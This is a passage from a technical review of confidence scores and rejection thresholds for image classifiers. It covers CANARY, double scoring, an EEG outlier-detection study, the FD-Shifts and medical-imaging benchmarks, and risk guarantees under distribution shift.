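| With Mahalanobis | 0.202 | 0.355 | 0.226 | 0.077 |
| With nearest neighbour | 0.197 | 0.335 | 0.229 | 0.079 |
| With ViM | 0.198 | 0.321 | 0.232 | 0.082 |

The best relative improvement on CIFAR-100 was 13% for far-OOD images and 3% for near-OOD images. On ImageNet, it was 21% and 6%. We would expect this pattern from the density ratio, because a score based on unfamiliar features helps little when an unseen class has familiar features. DS-F1 hardly changed on near-OOD images, rising on CIFAR-100 from 67.4% to at most 67.7%.

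Li and colleagues also ran one test in which they chose the thresholds beforehand. They used held-out CIFAR-100 images and CIFAR-10 as the unseen data to set thresholds for MSP and for ReAct, a score that limits unusually large features before computing the logits. They then applied the same thresholds to CIFAR-100 test images and handwritten digits:

| Rule | F1, validation | F1, test with the same thresholds | F1, best thresholds on the test set |
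|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 31.5% | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 31.7% | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 33.2% | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Double scoring still beat the better single score, by 1.1 percentage points. This is much better evidence for double scoring than the main tables, although it comes from one network and one change of unseen data. The thresholds transferred badly. The best pair for the test set would have raised F1 by 5.9 points, so choosing suitable thresholds mattered far more here than adding a second score.

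SURE+, a training method in the same paper, produced larger gains on near-OOD images than adding any second score did. It blends and distorts training images, looks for flat minima with a version of sharpness-aware minimisation, and uses a running average of the network's weights. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With MSP as the only score, F1 rose from 67.4% to 70.7% on near-OOD images and from 57.0% to 61.4% on far-OOD images. Much of the F1 gain may come from the network making fewer errors, which also benefits the user.

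### CANARY

Shin and Kim try to add only the information that MSP lacks. They first measured how well different distances in feature space detect errors, both alone and combined with MSP. When the distance was used alone, comparing an image with training images of its predicted class rather than all training images raised failure AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. With MSP added, the gain shrank to about 0.2 points, because MSP already contains most of the information about how well the image fits its class.

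Their method, CANARY, works on a trained network in four steps:

1. Developers take the training images that the network classifies correctly and find the main directions in which their features vary, usually 512 of them. For each image, they keep the residual, the part of the feature vector outside these directions.
2. For a new image, CANARY measures the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest stored residual in the predicted class. A gorilla that the network labels "bear" is therefore compared with bears.
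3. CANARY converts both scores to percentiles among correctly classified validation images. For MSP, the percentile m is the share of those images with an MSP no higher than the new image's. For the residual, the percentile r is the share with a larger distance.
4. It combines the percentiles into one score, with a weight w that developers choose on ordinary validation images.

CANARY score = w × ln m + (1 − w) × ln r

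Suppose an image has m = 0.6 but a residual so unusual that r = 0.001. With w = 0.95, it scores the same as an image with a typical residual (r = 0.5) and m = 0.43. With w = 0.7, it scores the same as an image with r = 0.5 and m = 0.04. Shin and Kim's procedure chose 0.95 for the ViT-B/16, whose MSP already ranked predictions well, and 0.7 for EfficientNet-B4, whose MSP ranked them less well.

They tested five networks on 77 shifts each: 15 kinds of corruption at five severities, a set of difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A) and the renditions in ImageNet-R. CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of the 385 conditions by excess AURC and in 379 by failure AUROC, and it never lost more than 0.0002 in AUROC. The average gains were small:

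| Network | Failure AUROC, MSP | Failure AUROC, CANARY | AUGRC, MSP | AUGRC, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0982 | 0.0980 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0961 | 0.0951 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.1553 | 0.1533 |

CANARY lowered AUGRC by 2 in 10,000 on ViT-B/16 and by 20 in 10,000 on EfficientNet-B4. The gains were larger on some natural shifts. On another transformer, Swin-B, failure AUROC rose from 0.820 to 0.839 on renditions.

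The count of 382 overstates the evidence because most of the conditions are corrupted copies of the same 50,000 photographs, not independent tests. A score that gives MSP a weight of 0.95 is also unlikely to fall far below MSP. Even so, none of the 19 other scores in the comparison was as safe. SIRC with the residual lost up to 0.039 in AUROC, and Mahalanobis-based scores lost far more on some networks.

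Results from two ViT-B/16 networks, which differed only in their final training, support Shin and Kim's claim that CANARY helps most where MSP is weak. The network with an MSP failure AUROC of 0.878 on ordinary images gained an average of 0.0008 from CANARY under shift, while the one with 0.865 gained 0.0042. Developers can therefore estimate from ordinary validation images whether CANARY is worth adding. But a poor MSP ranking can also come from the softmax formula. The comparison includes neither the logit gap nor Cattelan and Silva's normalised logits, which take less computation and fixed the ranking in some networks of this kind, so it is unclear how much of CANARY's gain requires the features.

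The first step, removing the main directions, may also matter less than Shin and Kim suggest. They argue that without it, a distance repeats information already in MSP. Yet on Swin-B, the combined AUROC differed by less than 0.001 between removing no directions and removing 512. Adding MSP seems to be enough to make the repeated information harmless.

CANARY cannot detect a shifted image that looks typical of the wrong class. If snow gives a gorilla the features of a bear, the image's residual is close to those of the stored bears and its MSP is high. Shin and Kim acknowledge this and suggest that detecting such errors requires evidence from outside these features. On ImageNet-A, where many images mislead classifiers, CANARY raised the failure AUROC of the ViT-B/16 only from 0.684 to 0.687. All of their shifted images belonged to known classes, so they did not test how well CANARY handles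 unseen ones.

### A test on brain recordings

Combining scores can bring much larger gains when a shift severely reduces the classifier's accuracy and the second score detects that shift almost perfectly. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) studied electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their classifier labels two-second recordings as normal or abnormal. They altered test recordings to mimic accidents that can happen in a clinic, such as swapped electrodes, a changed filter or the wrong sampling rate.

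Because the classifier has only two classes, a useful second score has to come from outside the softmax. Bomatter and Gouk used Signal in the Noise (SITN), which relies on a separate generative model trained on unlabelled recordings to learn a reversible conversion between random noise and EEG. SITN applies the reverse conversion to a new recording and checks whether the result looks like the noise used in training.

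The classifier was designed for 100 measurements per second. When Bomatter and Gouk supplied 200, SITN separated ordinary from altered recordings with an AUROC of 0.989. MSP's AUROC was 0.383, worse than chance, so the classifier tended to be more confident about the altered recordings. Among ordinary recordings, however, MSP predicted the classifier's accuracy well, except at the very highest confidence, while SITN gave little information about it.

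Their combined system requires a recording to pass both tests. They set the SITN threshold to reject about 1% of ordinary recordings. For the second test, they converted MSP to an estimated probability of being right, using held-out data, and rejected recordings below 60%. Neither threshold required examples of altered recordings:

| Rejection rule | Coverage, ordinary recordings | Accuracy, ordinary recordings | Coverage, half altered | Accuracy, half altered |
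|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| MSP | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The combined system had the same accuracy with and without altered recordings because it rejected nearly all of the altered ones. Rejecting them was right in this case, since the figures imply that the classifier labeled only about 54% of them correctly, little better than guessing between two labels.

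Other alterations did less harm. Bomatter and Gouk found that removing high frequencies had a smaller effect on accuracy in a second task, diagnosing dementia. SITN is also sensitive to this change, so a strict threshold would probably discard many correct predictions there. A clinic would need to know how much each kind of alteration harms its own classifier before rejecting recordings based on an outlier score alone.

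## Benchmarks that compare the methods across shifts

Most of the results so far come from papers that propose a confidence score and choose their own tests for it. Benchmarks by researchers who aren't proposing a score are a useful check on those results. The broadest is FD-Shifts, in which Jaeger and colleagues tested scores from all four lines of research on the same shifts.

### The design of FD-Shifts

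Jaeger and colleagues had three complaints about earlier tests. First, each line of research compared only its own methods, often with measures that excluded methods from the other lines.

Second, the tests covered few causes of error. Researchers who study robustness, a classifier's ability to stay accurate under shift, had already collected corrupted images, photographs from new places and scans from new hospitals, but hardly anyone had used these to test confidence scores. Jaeger and colleagues also object to the term "near-OOD", because a blurred or unusual member of a known class is even closer to the training data.

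The third complaint is that OOD detection uses the outlier label although most of its papers aim to detect errors. FD-Shifts therefore uses the failure label throughout and ranks scores by AURC. It covers these shifts:

| Kind of shift | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| New place | Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | Other camera locations |
| New hospital | Tissue scans (CAMELYON-17) | Scans from other hospitals |
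| Unseen sub-classes | ImageNet photographs in 13 broad classes (BREEDS) | New varieties of the same classes |
| Unseen sub-classes | CIFAR-100 in 20 broad classes | One held-out variety per class |
| Corruption | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | 15 corruptions at five levels |
| Near-OOD | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | The other CIFAR set |
| Near-OOD | House numbers or iWildCam, without 40% of the classes | The held-out classes |
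| Far-OOD | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or house numbers | Images from an unrelated set |

Jaeger and colleagues tested small convolutional networks (CNNs), such as VGG-13 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They compared 12 scores on the CNNs. These included MSP, entropy and the maximum logit, versions of each that average 50 passes with dropout, and the learned scores of ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers, and DeVries and Taylor. They tested Mahalanobis distance only on the transformer. Most results are averages over five training runs, with softmax computed in 64-bit arithmetic to avoid rounding. They also tried OpenHybrid, but could not reproduce its published results even with the original code.

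In the tests on unseen classes, they removed misclassified images from familiar classes, because counting those as failures would penalise a score for missing errors unrelated to the new classes.

### The FD-Shifts results

No published method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range. The table gives AURC × 1000 for some of the tests, and a dash marks a combination that the benchmark does not include:

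| Classifier and test images | MSP | MSP with dropout | Maximum logit | ConfidNet | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, iWildCam, no shift | 62.3 | 52.6 | 90.2 | 143 | – |
| CNN, iWildCam, new locations | 69.5 | 65.9 | 87.8 | 144 | – |
| CNN, tissue scans, new hospitals | 143 | 151 | 143 | 132 | – |
| CNN, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 289 | 269 | 312 | 290 | – |
| CNN, CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet | 321 | 318 | 270 | 285 | – |
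| ViT, CIFAR-100, unseen sub-classes | 70.0 | 76.3 | 86.1 | – | 158 |
| ViT, tissue scans, new hospitals | 62.5 | 304 | 61.0 | – | 95.1 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 238 | 240 | 226 | – | 219 |

On wildlife photographs, ConfidNet's AURC was more than twice MSP's, with or without new camera locations. Mahalanobis distance did equally badly on unseen sub-classes. OOD detection scores had an advantage only on unseen classes, mainly far-OOD ones.

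The conclusion covers the whole range of tests, but some methods did best on individual ones. On tissue scans, ConfidNet had a lower AURC than both softmax baselines. Its AURC was 132 at the new hospitals and 5.0 on ordinary scans, where MSP had 10.1 without dropout and 6.9 with it. Results on this dataset varied so much that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs.

The conclusion also slightly overstates how well softmax performs, because it counts the better of two baselines in each test. A developer has to choose one in advance, and results on ordinary test images can be a poor basis for that choice. On ordinary tissue scans, dropout lowered the transformer's AURC from 0.09 to 0.05, but at new hospitals the version with dropout had an AURC of 304, nearly five times as high as plain MSP.

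The choice of classifier often mattered more than the choice of score. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, MSP had an AURC of 289 with the CNN and 69 with the transformer, while the best of the 12 scores lowered the CNN's AURC only to 268. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the transformer's advantage to its higher accuracy, since it ranked its predictions about as well as the CNN did. The transformer had the lower AURC on every dataset except iWildCam. They suggest that wildlife photographs may differ too much from the transformer's pretraining data, but note that tissue scans, on which it did well, seem even more different.

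FD-Shifts also tested whether expected entropy and mutual information separate two kinds of uncertainty. Expected entropy measures doubt within each prediction, and mutual information measures disagreement between predictions. If the doubt comes from ambiguous data and the disagreement from gaps in the model's knowledge, expected entropy should work better on ordinary images and mutual information on unseen classes. Expected entropy was generally better on ordinary images, but mutual information had no consistent advantage on unseen classes. On held-out wildlife species, for instance, the CNN's AURC was 175 with expected entropy and 218 with mutual information. Both measures came from dropout in a single network, so an ensemble of independently trained networks might still separate the two kinds of uncertainty more clearly.

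FD-Shifts does not include deep ensembles, energy, ViM, the gap between the top two logits or any method published after 2022. The benchmark covers only images, and its CNNs were weak by the standards of the time. The transformer's results on "unseen" classes need some caution, because it was pretrained on ImageNet, and the images in BREEDS and TinyImageNet come from ImageNet.

### Medical images

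Medical benchmarks give similar results. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. It measured failure AUROC and the share of errors accepted by a threshold that keeps 80% of the correct predictions. Failure AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but the share of accepted errors was still very high on most. No score consistently beat softmax confidence. Repeating the comparison for most of the scores with two other network designs gave the same result.

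One of the scores, TrustScore, is the distance from an image to the nearest training image outside the predicted class, divided by the distance to the nearest one inside it. A ratio of 3 means the predicted class is three times as close. TrustScore did well on several datasets but badly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes were less clearly separated in the network's features.

Ensembles of three networks made the classifier more accurate but did not consistently improve the ranking of its predictions. On kidney cells, for example, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 68.2%.

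Bernhardt and colleagues meant to test images without shift, although the training and test images in their colon dataset came from different clinical centres. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, added shift deliberately. They corrupted images with blur, noise, distortion and changes in brightness, and held out images from particular clinics or with particular forms of disease. Some of their results, again as AURC × 1000:

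| Test images | MSP | MSP with dropout | ConfidNet | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, no shift | 153 | 149 | 151 | 147 |
| Chest X-rays, new sources | 231 | 221 | 228 | 235 |
| Cell microscopy, no shift | 133 | 126 | 219 | 129 |
| Cell microscopy, new batches | 324 | 318 | 619 | 514 |
| Lung nodules, no shift | 66.9 | 58.0 | 57.7 | 49.9 |
| Lung nodules, unseen forms | 121 | 115 | 157 | 202 |
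| Skin lesions, no shift | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Skin lesions, unseen types | 493 | 493 | 511 | 455 |

MSP with dropout did best overall. Of the four methods in the table, DeVries and Taylor's did best on familiar lung nodules but worst on unseen forms, so a hospital that tested only on familiar nodules would have missed this weakness.

For skin lesions, MSP had exactly the same AURC with and without dropout in every condition. Averaging many random passes would normally change at least some digits, so dropout may not have been active in that network. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether dropout helps.

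On unseen types of skin lesion, about half of the accepted predictions were wrong, averaged over all coverages, and none of the nine scores brought this below 45%. Bungert and colleagues examined confident errors after a change of clinic and found malignant lesions that were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training set. Some of these lesions lay deep among the benign ones in the network's feature space, so a score based on those features would rate them as typical benign lesions. Artificially brightening an image could also make a malignant lesion look benign.

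A method's average performance over several clinics can hide large differences between them. The method of DeVries and Taylor performed best when the new skin images came from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, but did poorly on images from a hospital in Barcelona. On chest X-rays, dropout made results worse on darkened images and better on brightened ones. A hospital cannot assume that the best method in a benchmark will be the best for its own equipment. Bungert and colleagues concluded that, in general, current systems were not reliable enough for clinical use.

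### How far the ranking is from perfect

Comparing scores with MSP does not tell us how much better a score could be. Rabanser and Papernot instead compare a classifier's selective accuracy, which is 1 minus its selective risk, with that of a perfect ranking:

gap = selective accuracy of a perfect ranking − actual selective accuracy

They compute the gap at every coverage and trace it to five sources:

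1. Some images are ambiguous or have unreliable labels, so even the best possible classifier would get some of them wrong.
2. The classifier may be too simple to learn the best answer for every image.
3. The confidence score may rank a prediction that is likely to be wrong above one that is likely to be right.
4. A finite test set introduces random variation, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n images.
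5. Training may stop short of the best weights, or the test images may differ from the training images.

Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 80% and accepts 80% of its inputs. If its selective accuracy is 92%, it falls 8 percentage points short of a perfect ranking, which would accept only correct predictions. If accepting the predictions with the highest true probability of being right would give 95%, a better score could recover 3 of those points. The other 5 would remain because even predictions that are likely to be right are sometimes wrong. Reducing those errors requires cleaner labels or a better classifier.

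Rabanser and Papernot also give an upper bound on the gap, but it contains a mistake. With two classes, they measure the classifier's limits by the difference between the probability that its prediction is right and the probability of class 1. If an image has a 10% chance of belonging to class 1 and the classifier predicts class 1, both probabilities are 0.1 and the difference is zero, although the other prediction would be right 90% of the time. Replacing the probability of class 1 with that of the more likely class gives a difference of 0.8 and makes the bound valid. The mistake doesn't affect their list of the gap's sources.

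However, Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the sources of the gap interact, so the terms of the bound do not measure separate shares of it. For example, a bad ranking lets more ambiguous images through, which also increases the noise among accepted predictions.

In their experiments on CIFAR-100, larger networks came closer to the perfect ranking. Temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but hardly changed the gap to that ranking, self-adaptive training reduced it slightly, and ensembles of five networks reduced it most. A difference in measures may explain why ensembles did well here but had weak results on medical images. The average gap is the excess AURC, which can fall when accuracy rises, whereas Bernhardt and colleagues used a measure that isolates the ranking.

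Rabanser and Papernot studied shift using corrupted CIFAR-10 images and tissue scans from a new hospital. The gap widened as the corruption became more severe and was also wider at the new hospital. They interpret this as a sign that rejection no longer isolates the easy images.

Lower accuracy can widen the gap even if the ranking has not deteriorated. But Zhu and colleagues found that failure AUROC fell on corrupted images, which shows that corruption damages the ranking too. Under covariate shift, a system therefore makes more errors and is worse at detecting them.

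### A larger comparison on unseen classes

The largest follow-up to FD-Shifts covers only unseen classes and errors on ordinary images. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores, including many that FD-Shifts lacks. They trained VGG-13 networks from scratch with the training methods of ConfidNet, DeVries and Taylor, and Deep Gamblers, and fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers. The known classes came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. As in FD-Shifts, the tests on unseen classes left out misclassified images of known classes.

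The sets of unseen images showed scenes, textures or house numbers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used CLIP's image and text features to measure how far each set was from the known classes, and divided the sets into near, middle and far groups. The near group is near only relative to the other two, since none of the sets consists of classes chosen to resemble the known ones. The results may therefore not apply to new classes that do resemble them, such as meerkats shown to a classifier for apes and bears.

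They ranked the scores by AURC and AUGRC and used statistical tests to find the group that tied for first place. They did not correct these tests for the large number of comparisons. A correction could add scores to a winning group but would not remove any, so a score's inclusion in a group is more reliable than its exclusion.

| Test images | CNNs trained from scratch | Fine-tuned transformers |
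|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | Softmax-based and learned confidence scores | Softmax-based scores |
| Unseen, near group | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent winner |
| Unseen, middle group | CTM, fDBD, energy | Reconstruction error |
| Unseen, far group | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

CTM compares the direction of an image's feature vector with the average direction of each class. fDBD measures how far the features are from the decision boundaries. NNGuide combines the classifier's confidence with similarity to the nearest training images. Reconstruction error, which is similar to ViM's residual, measures how much information is lost by compressing the features to their main directions of variation and then rebuilding them. pNML is a score computed at the network's output.

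Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute these differences to the geometry of the features. In neural collapse, which often occurs late in training, the features of each class move towards that class's average, the averages spread out evenly, and the final layer's weights align with them. One measure of neural collapse is the mismatch between the weights and the class averages, which is zero when they are fully aligned. This mismatch was 0.03 to 0.13 for the CNNs and 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformers.

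If every class forms a tight cluster around its average, an image's distance or angle to that average helps show whether the image is foreign. If the clusters are loose, familiar images can also be far from their class averages, and features outside the main directions may be a better sign. This explanation fits the results, but the CNNs and transformers also differed in design and pretraining, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of geometry. Comparisons between networks of the same type provide better evidence. In these comparisons, the scores tended to rank similarly on networks with similar geometry, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. These correlations do not establish a cause either, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest training networks with controlled amounts of collapse to test for one.

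Deliberately increasing collapse may make the network worse at generalising to new data. They cite earlier work in which stronger collapse had this effect, although it also made unseen classes easier to detect.

They also tried to predict which scores would work well for a new network from eight measurements of its geometry, without any unseen images. They fitted the prediction rule on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks, where it shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores. In each test, they measured how far the best score on the shortlist fell short of the best of all 22. The average shortfall was 55% to 80% smaller than for CTM, the best single score to use everywhere.

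This result overstates how useful the method is, because a developer does not know which of the eight scores will be best, and a longer list is more likely to contain a good one. Random shortlists of the same length reduced the shortfall by 30% to 61%. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones. For now, the method seems useful only for moving between closely related CNNs.

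Results on small datasets also transferred badly to ImageNet. On the small sets, Mahalanobis++ usually beat ordinary Mahalanobis distance but was rarely in a winning group. On the ImageNet networks, it was the best score in 34% of the tests, more often than any other score, while the ordinary version was best in 6%. This supports Müller and Hein's case for normalising the features, and it means that a benchmark on CIFAR images can miss a score that works well on large networks.

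### What the test suites leave out

Researchers often use three other suites alongside FD-Shifts. OpenOOD compares methods for detecting unseen classes. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs altered with the corruptions that FD-Shifts uses. WILDS collects shifts that occur in practice, including the wildlife photographs and tissue scans.

| Suite | What changes | What it measures | Main omission for failure detection |
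|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD | Near-OOD and far-OOD classes | Outlier detection | Whether the classifier's prediction is right |
| ImageNet-C | Corruptions at five levels | Classifier accuracy | Confidence scores, unseen classes |
| WILDS | Places, hospitals, group frequencies | Classifier accuracy | Confidence scores, unseen classes |
| FD-Shifts | Corruptions, places, hospitals, sub-classes, unseen classes | AURC with the failure label | Text and other data, recent scores, mixtures of shifts |

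Researchers can use ImageNet-C and WILDS to test rejection by adding a confidence score and computing AURC or AUGRC, as Jaeger and colleagues did with the WILDS images. OpenOOD's standard measures are harder to adapt because they rely on the outlier label.

FD-Shifts reports each shift separately. A hospital may receive scans from a new machine, blurred scans and scans of an unknown disease in the same week, and one threshold has to work for all of them. A score that outperforms MSP on one shift but not on another could do better or worse than MSP on this mixture, depending on how common each shift is.

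FD-Shifts also does not isolate changes in class frequency, which Kalita and Singh found can matter in a set of retinal scans. Their networks made many wrong predictions that stayed the same when the image changed slightly, and mean consistency was well above accuracy. The official training and test sets contained the diseases in different proportions, and correcting for this removed about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy. Differences in disease frequency therefore explained part of what had looked like a failure caused by unfamiliar images.

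### Whether the softmax result still holds

For ordinary images, later benchmarks largely confirm the result. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found softmax-based scores among the best for both kinds of network they tested, and Kalita and Singh found that MSP was better on average than perturbation consistency in every family of networks they tried. The main exceptions are large ImageNet networks whose softmax scores rank correct and incorrect predictions poorly, such as EfficientNet-V2-XL. For these networks, which FD-Shifts did not include, other scores computed from the same logits do much better.

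There is less evidence for covariate shift, because none of these later benchmarks tests recent scores on FD-Shifts' full range of corruptions, new places and new hospitals. In smaller studies, the logit gap clearly beat MSP on shifted ImageNet images, while likelihood ratios and CANARY gave smaller gains and perturbation consistency helped mainly with noise. These studies weaken the case for MSP as the default on large networks, but they do not identify a feature-based score that reliably replaces it under covariate shift.

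FD-Shifts showed exceptions for unseen classes, and newer tests add to them. Scores based on energy, feature directions and residuals can all beat MSP when the unseen images are plainly different from the known classes. Double scoring also brought its largest gains on such images. The evidence for these alternatives is weaker when the unseen classes resemble the known ones. MSP kept its lead at failure detection on ImageNet-OOD. Mahalanobis++ had a large advantage on NINCO, but this was measured by the outlier label and has not been tested for detecting errors.

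## Setting the threshold, and what can be guaranteed under shift

A developer with a good ranking of predictions must still choose where to stop accepting them. Suppose a hospital wants at most 5% errors among accepted predictions. The obvious method is to try thresholds on labelled held-out images and keep the lowest one with an observed error rate under 5%. The true rate will often be higher, because the number of errors varies by chance and the search favours thresholds that happened to get few errors.

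### An error rate with a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the observed error rate with an upper bound on the true one. Their procedure, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), works with any trained classifier and any confidence score:

1. Rank the m held-out images by confidence. The first candidate threshold accepts the most confident half.
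2. Count the accepted images n and the errors k among them, and compute an upper bound b on the true selective risk.
3. If b is below the target, move halfway towards accepting everything. Otherwise, move halfway towards accepting nothing.
4. Keep halving the remaining range, for log₂ m steps in all (rounded up).

The bound b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ, summed from j = 0 to k

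where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were higher than b, so few errors would occur with a probability below δ. With no errors the equation reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ, so 500 accepted images without a mistake give a bound of 0.6% at δ = 0.05.

Each additional threshold tested adds another chance that a bound is false. SGR therefore computes each bound with δ divided by the number of steps, which keeps the total probability of a false bound at or below δ.

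With 1,000 held-out images there are ten steps, so each bound uses 0.05/10 = 0.005. For a target of 5%, the first five steps might go like this:

| Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 2.8% | accept more |
| 750 | 18 | 2.4% | 4.2% | accept more |
| 875 | 40 | 4.6% | 6.7% | accept fewer |
| 812 | 23 | 2.8% | 4.7% | accept more |
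| 843 | 30 | 3.6% | 5.5% | accept fewer |

The remaining steps search thresholds that accept between 812 and 843 images. The threshold that accepts 875 has an observed error rate below the target, but the evidence is too weak to certify it. If the developer had chosen the threshold that accepts 812 images in advance, its bound would have been 4.0% instead of 4.7%.

In their experiments, Geifman and El-Yaniv used MSP as the score and set δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a target error rate of 1% gave 78.6% coverage and a 0.92% error rate on separate test images. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a 5% target gave 48.8% coverage and a 4.7% error rate. None of the test error rates they report exceeded the bound.

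However, the proof has a gap because it treats every threshold as fixed before the labels are seen, while the search uses the labels to choose the next one. A simple, safe correction would divide δ by the number of thresholds the search could have reached, about 1,000 here. The bound for 812 images would then be 5.8%, which misses the target.

*ShiftGuard* avoids the problem by using a different set of images to fix its list of thresholds in advance. It compares five scores for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 21 thresholds for each score and three sizes of calibration set (the labelled images that supply the counts). This gives 315 rules, so each bound uses 0.05/315. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 5%, the best rule based on entropy accepted 846 images with 15 errors, an observed error rate of 1.8% with a bound of 4.0%. On the test set, this rule had a coverage of 84.8%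 and an error rate of 2.05%, which is well under the target because the bound has to hold for all 315 rules at once.

Small calibration sets reduce coverage. For the entropy score, coverage fell to 80.6% with 500 calibration images and 70.8% with 250. A score based on feature distances could not certify the 5% target with 250 images. Under this correction, even 250 accepted images with no errors would give a bound of 3.4%, so no score could have certified a 3% target.

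*ShiftGuard* tested only clean images, from one dataset and one training run. Its guarantee, like SGR's, assumes that the calibration and future images are drawn independently from the same distribution.

### When the mixture changes

The guarantee can fail under shift even if the ranking stays perfect. Suppose a classifier gets 98% of easy images and 70% of hard images right, and in both groups every right prediction scores above every wrong one. The developer has a 3% error target and wants high coverage, so the threshold accepts all the right predictions and the highest-scoring errors, which are half of the errors on easy images and two thirds of the errors on hard ones.

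| Per 1,000 images | 10% hard | 50% hard |
|---|---|---|
| Easy images: accepted, of which wrong | 891, 9 | 495, 5 |
| Hard images: accepted, of which wrong | 90, 20 | 450, 100 |
| Coverage | 98.1% | 94.5% |
| Selective risk | 3.0% | 11.1% |

Failure AUROC is 1 in both columns, and nothing has changed within either group. The selective risk nearly quadruples because it is an average over the accepted images, and more of them now come from the group where 22% of accepted predictions are wrong. A stricter threshold that accepts only 25 errors could bring the risk back to 2.9%, at a coverage of 86.5%. But the developer cannot find that threshold without labels from the new mixture or some knowledge of how it differs from the old one.

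Real shifts usually do more damage because they also worsen the ranking. Unseen classes are the extreme case of a hard group, with an error rate of 100%.

Few studies measure how a fixed threshold performs under shift. In an appendix to FD-Shifts, Jaeger and colleagues used SGR to set thresholds for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, with a target error rate of 15% and several values of δ. On ordinary test images, the error rate exceeded the target negligibly, if at all. On corrupted images, the guarantees began to fail, starting with the least cautious values of δ. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that practitioners could run such tests to get a rough sense of how far the error rate might exceed its target, and that a more cautious δ might counteract some expected shift.

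A smaller δ leaves some slack, because the classifier has to do better on the calibration images. But the slack reflects uncertainty about a finite sample, so it shrinks as the calibration set grows and would protect a hospital less if it collected more labels. Lowering the target creates a safety margin more directly, though the right size for the margin can't be determined without knowing the shift.

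In the EEG study by Bomatter and Gouk, the error rate under a fixed MSP threshold nearly doubled when half of the recordings were altered. The thresholds that Li and colleagues chose on validation data also transferred badly to a new mixture of images.

### Why no fixed rule is safe against every shift

Suppose a developer fixes a classifier, a score and a threshold before seeing any input from the new setting, and promises a selective risk of at most 5% whatever the shift. A short argument shows that the promise cannot hold:

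1. If the rule is to be of any use, it must accept some input x whose label nobody has checked. Let k be the class it predicts for x.
2. Without assumptions about how labels depend on inputs, the training and calibration data are compatible with a world in which the true class of x is not k.
3. In that world, let every input in the new setting be x. The rule accepts them all and gets them all wrong, so its selective risk is 100%.

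This is covariate shift, since the frequency of x changes but its label does not. A better confidence score does not help, because the score is part of the fixed rule. The argument applies to any rule that does more than repeat labels it already has.

Something much like the third step can happen in practice, though the step looks artificial. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that a spammer who finds one explicit image that passes a filter can send it over and over.

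Developers could detect the large number of copies from unlabelled inputs in the new setting, but they could not learn the label from those inputs. To get a guarantee, they therefore have to either assume something about the labels, the shift or both, or collect new labels.

New labels are often the simplest solution. If the hospital keeps one threshold and finds 10 errors when it checks 350 accepted predictions from the new scanner, the upper bound on the error rate among accepted predictions is 4.8% at δ = 0.05. With no errors, 59 checks are enough for a bound of 5%. These bounds hold only while the scanner's images stay the same.

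### Reweighting the calibration data

If labels are too expensive, developers can try to make the old calibration data resemble the new inputs. The method is called importance weighting. Each calibration image gets the weight

w(x) = density of x among the new inputs / density of x among the old inputs

and the estimated selective risk is the total weight of the wrong accepted images divided by the total weight of all accepted images. In the two-group example, easy images get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and hard ones 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted estimate is 105/945 = 11.1%, exactly the risk in the new mixture.

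The same weights can produce a guarantee. If the developer keeps all 100 hard calibration images and a random ninth of the 900 easy ones, the remaining 200 can be treated as a sample from the new mixture, and the binomial bound applies again. This discards 800 labelled images. In general, the method keeps about one image in w_max, where w_max is the largest weight.

Weighted conformal prediction uses the same idea. Ordinary conformal prediction outputs a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and uses calibration scores to decide how large the set must be. The weighted version weights each calibration score by w(x).

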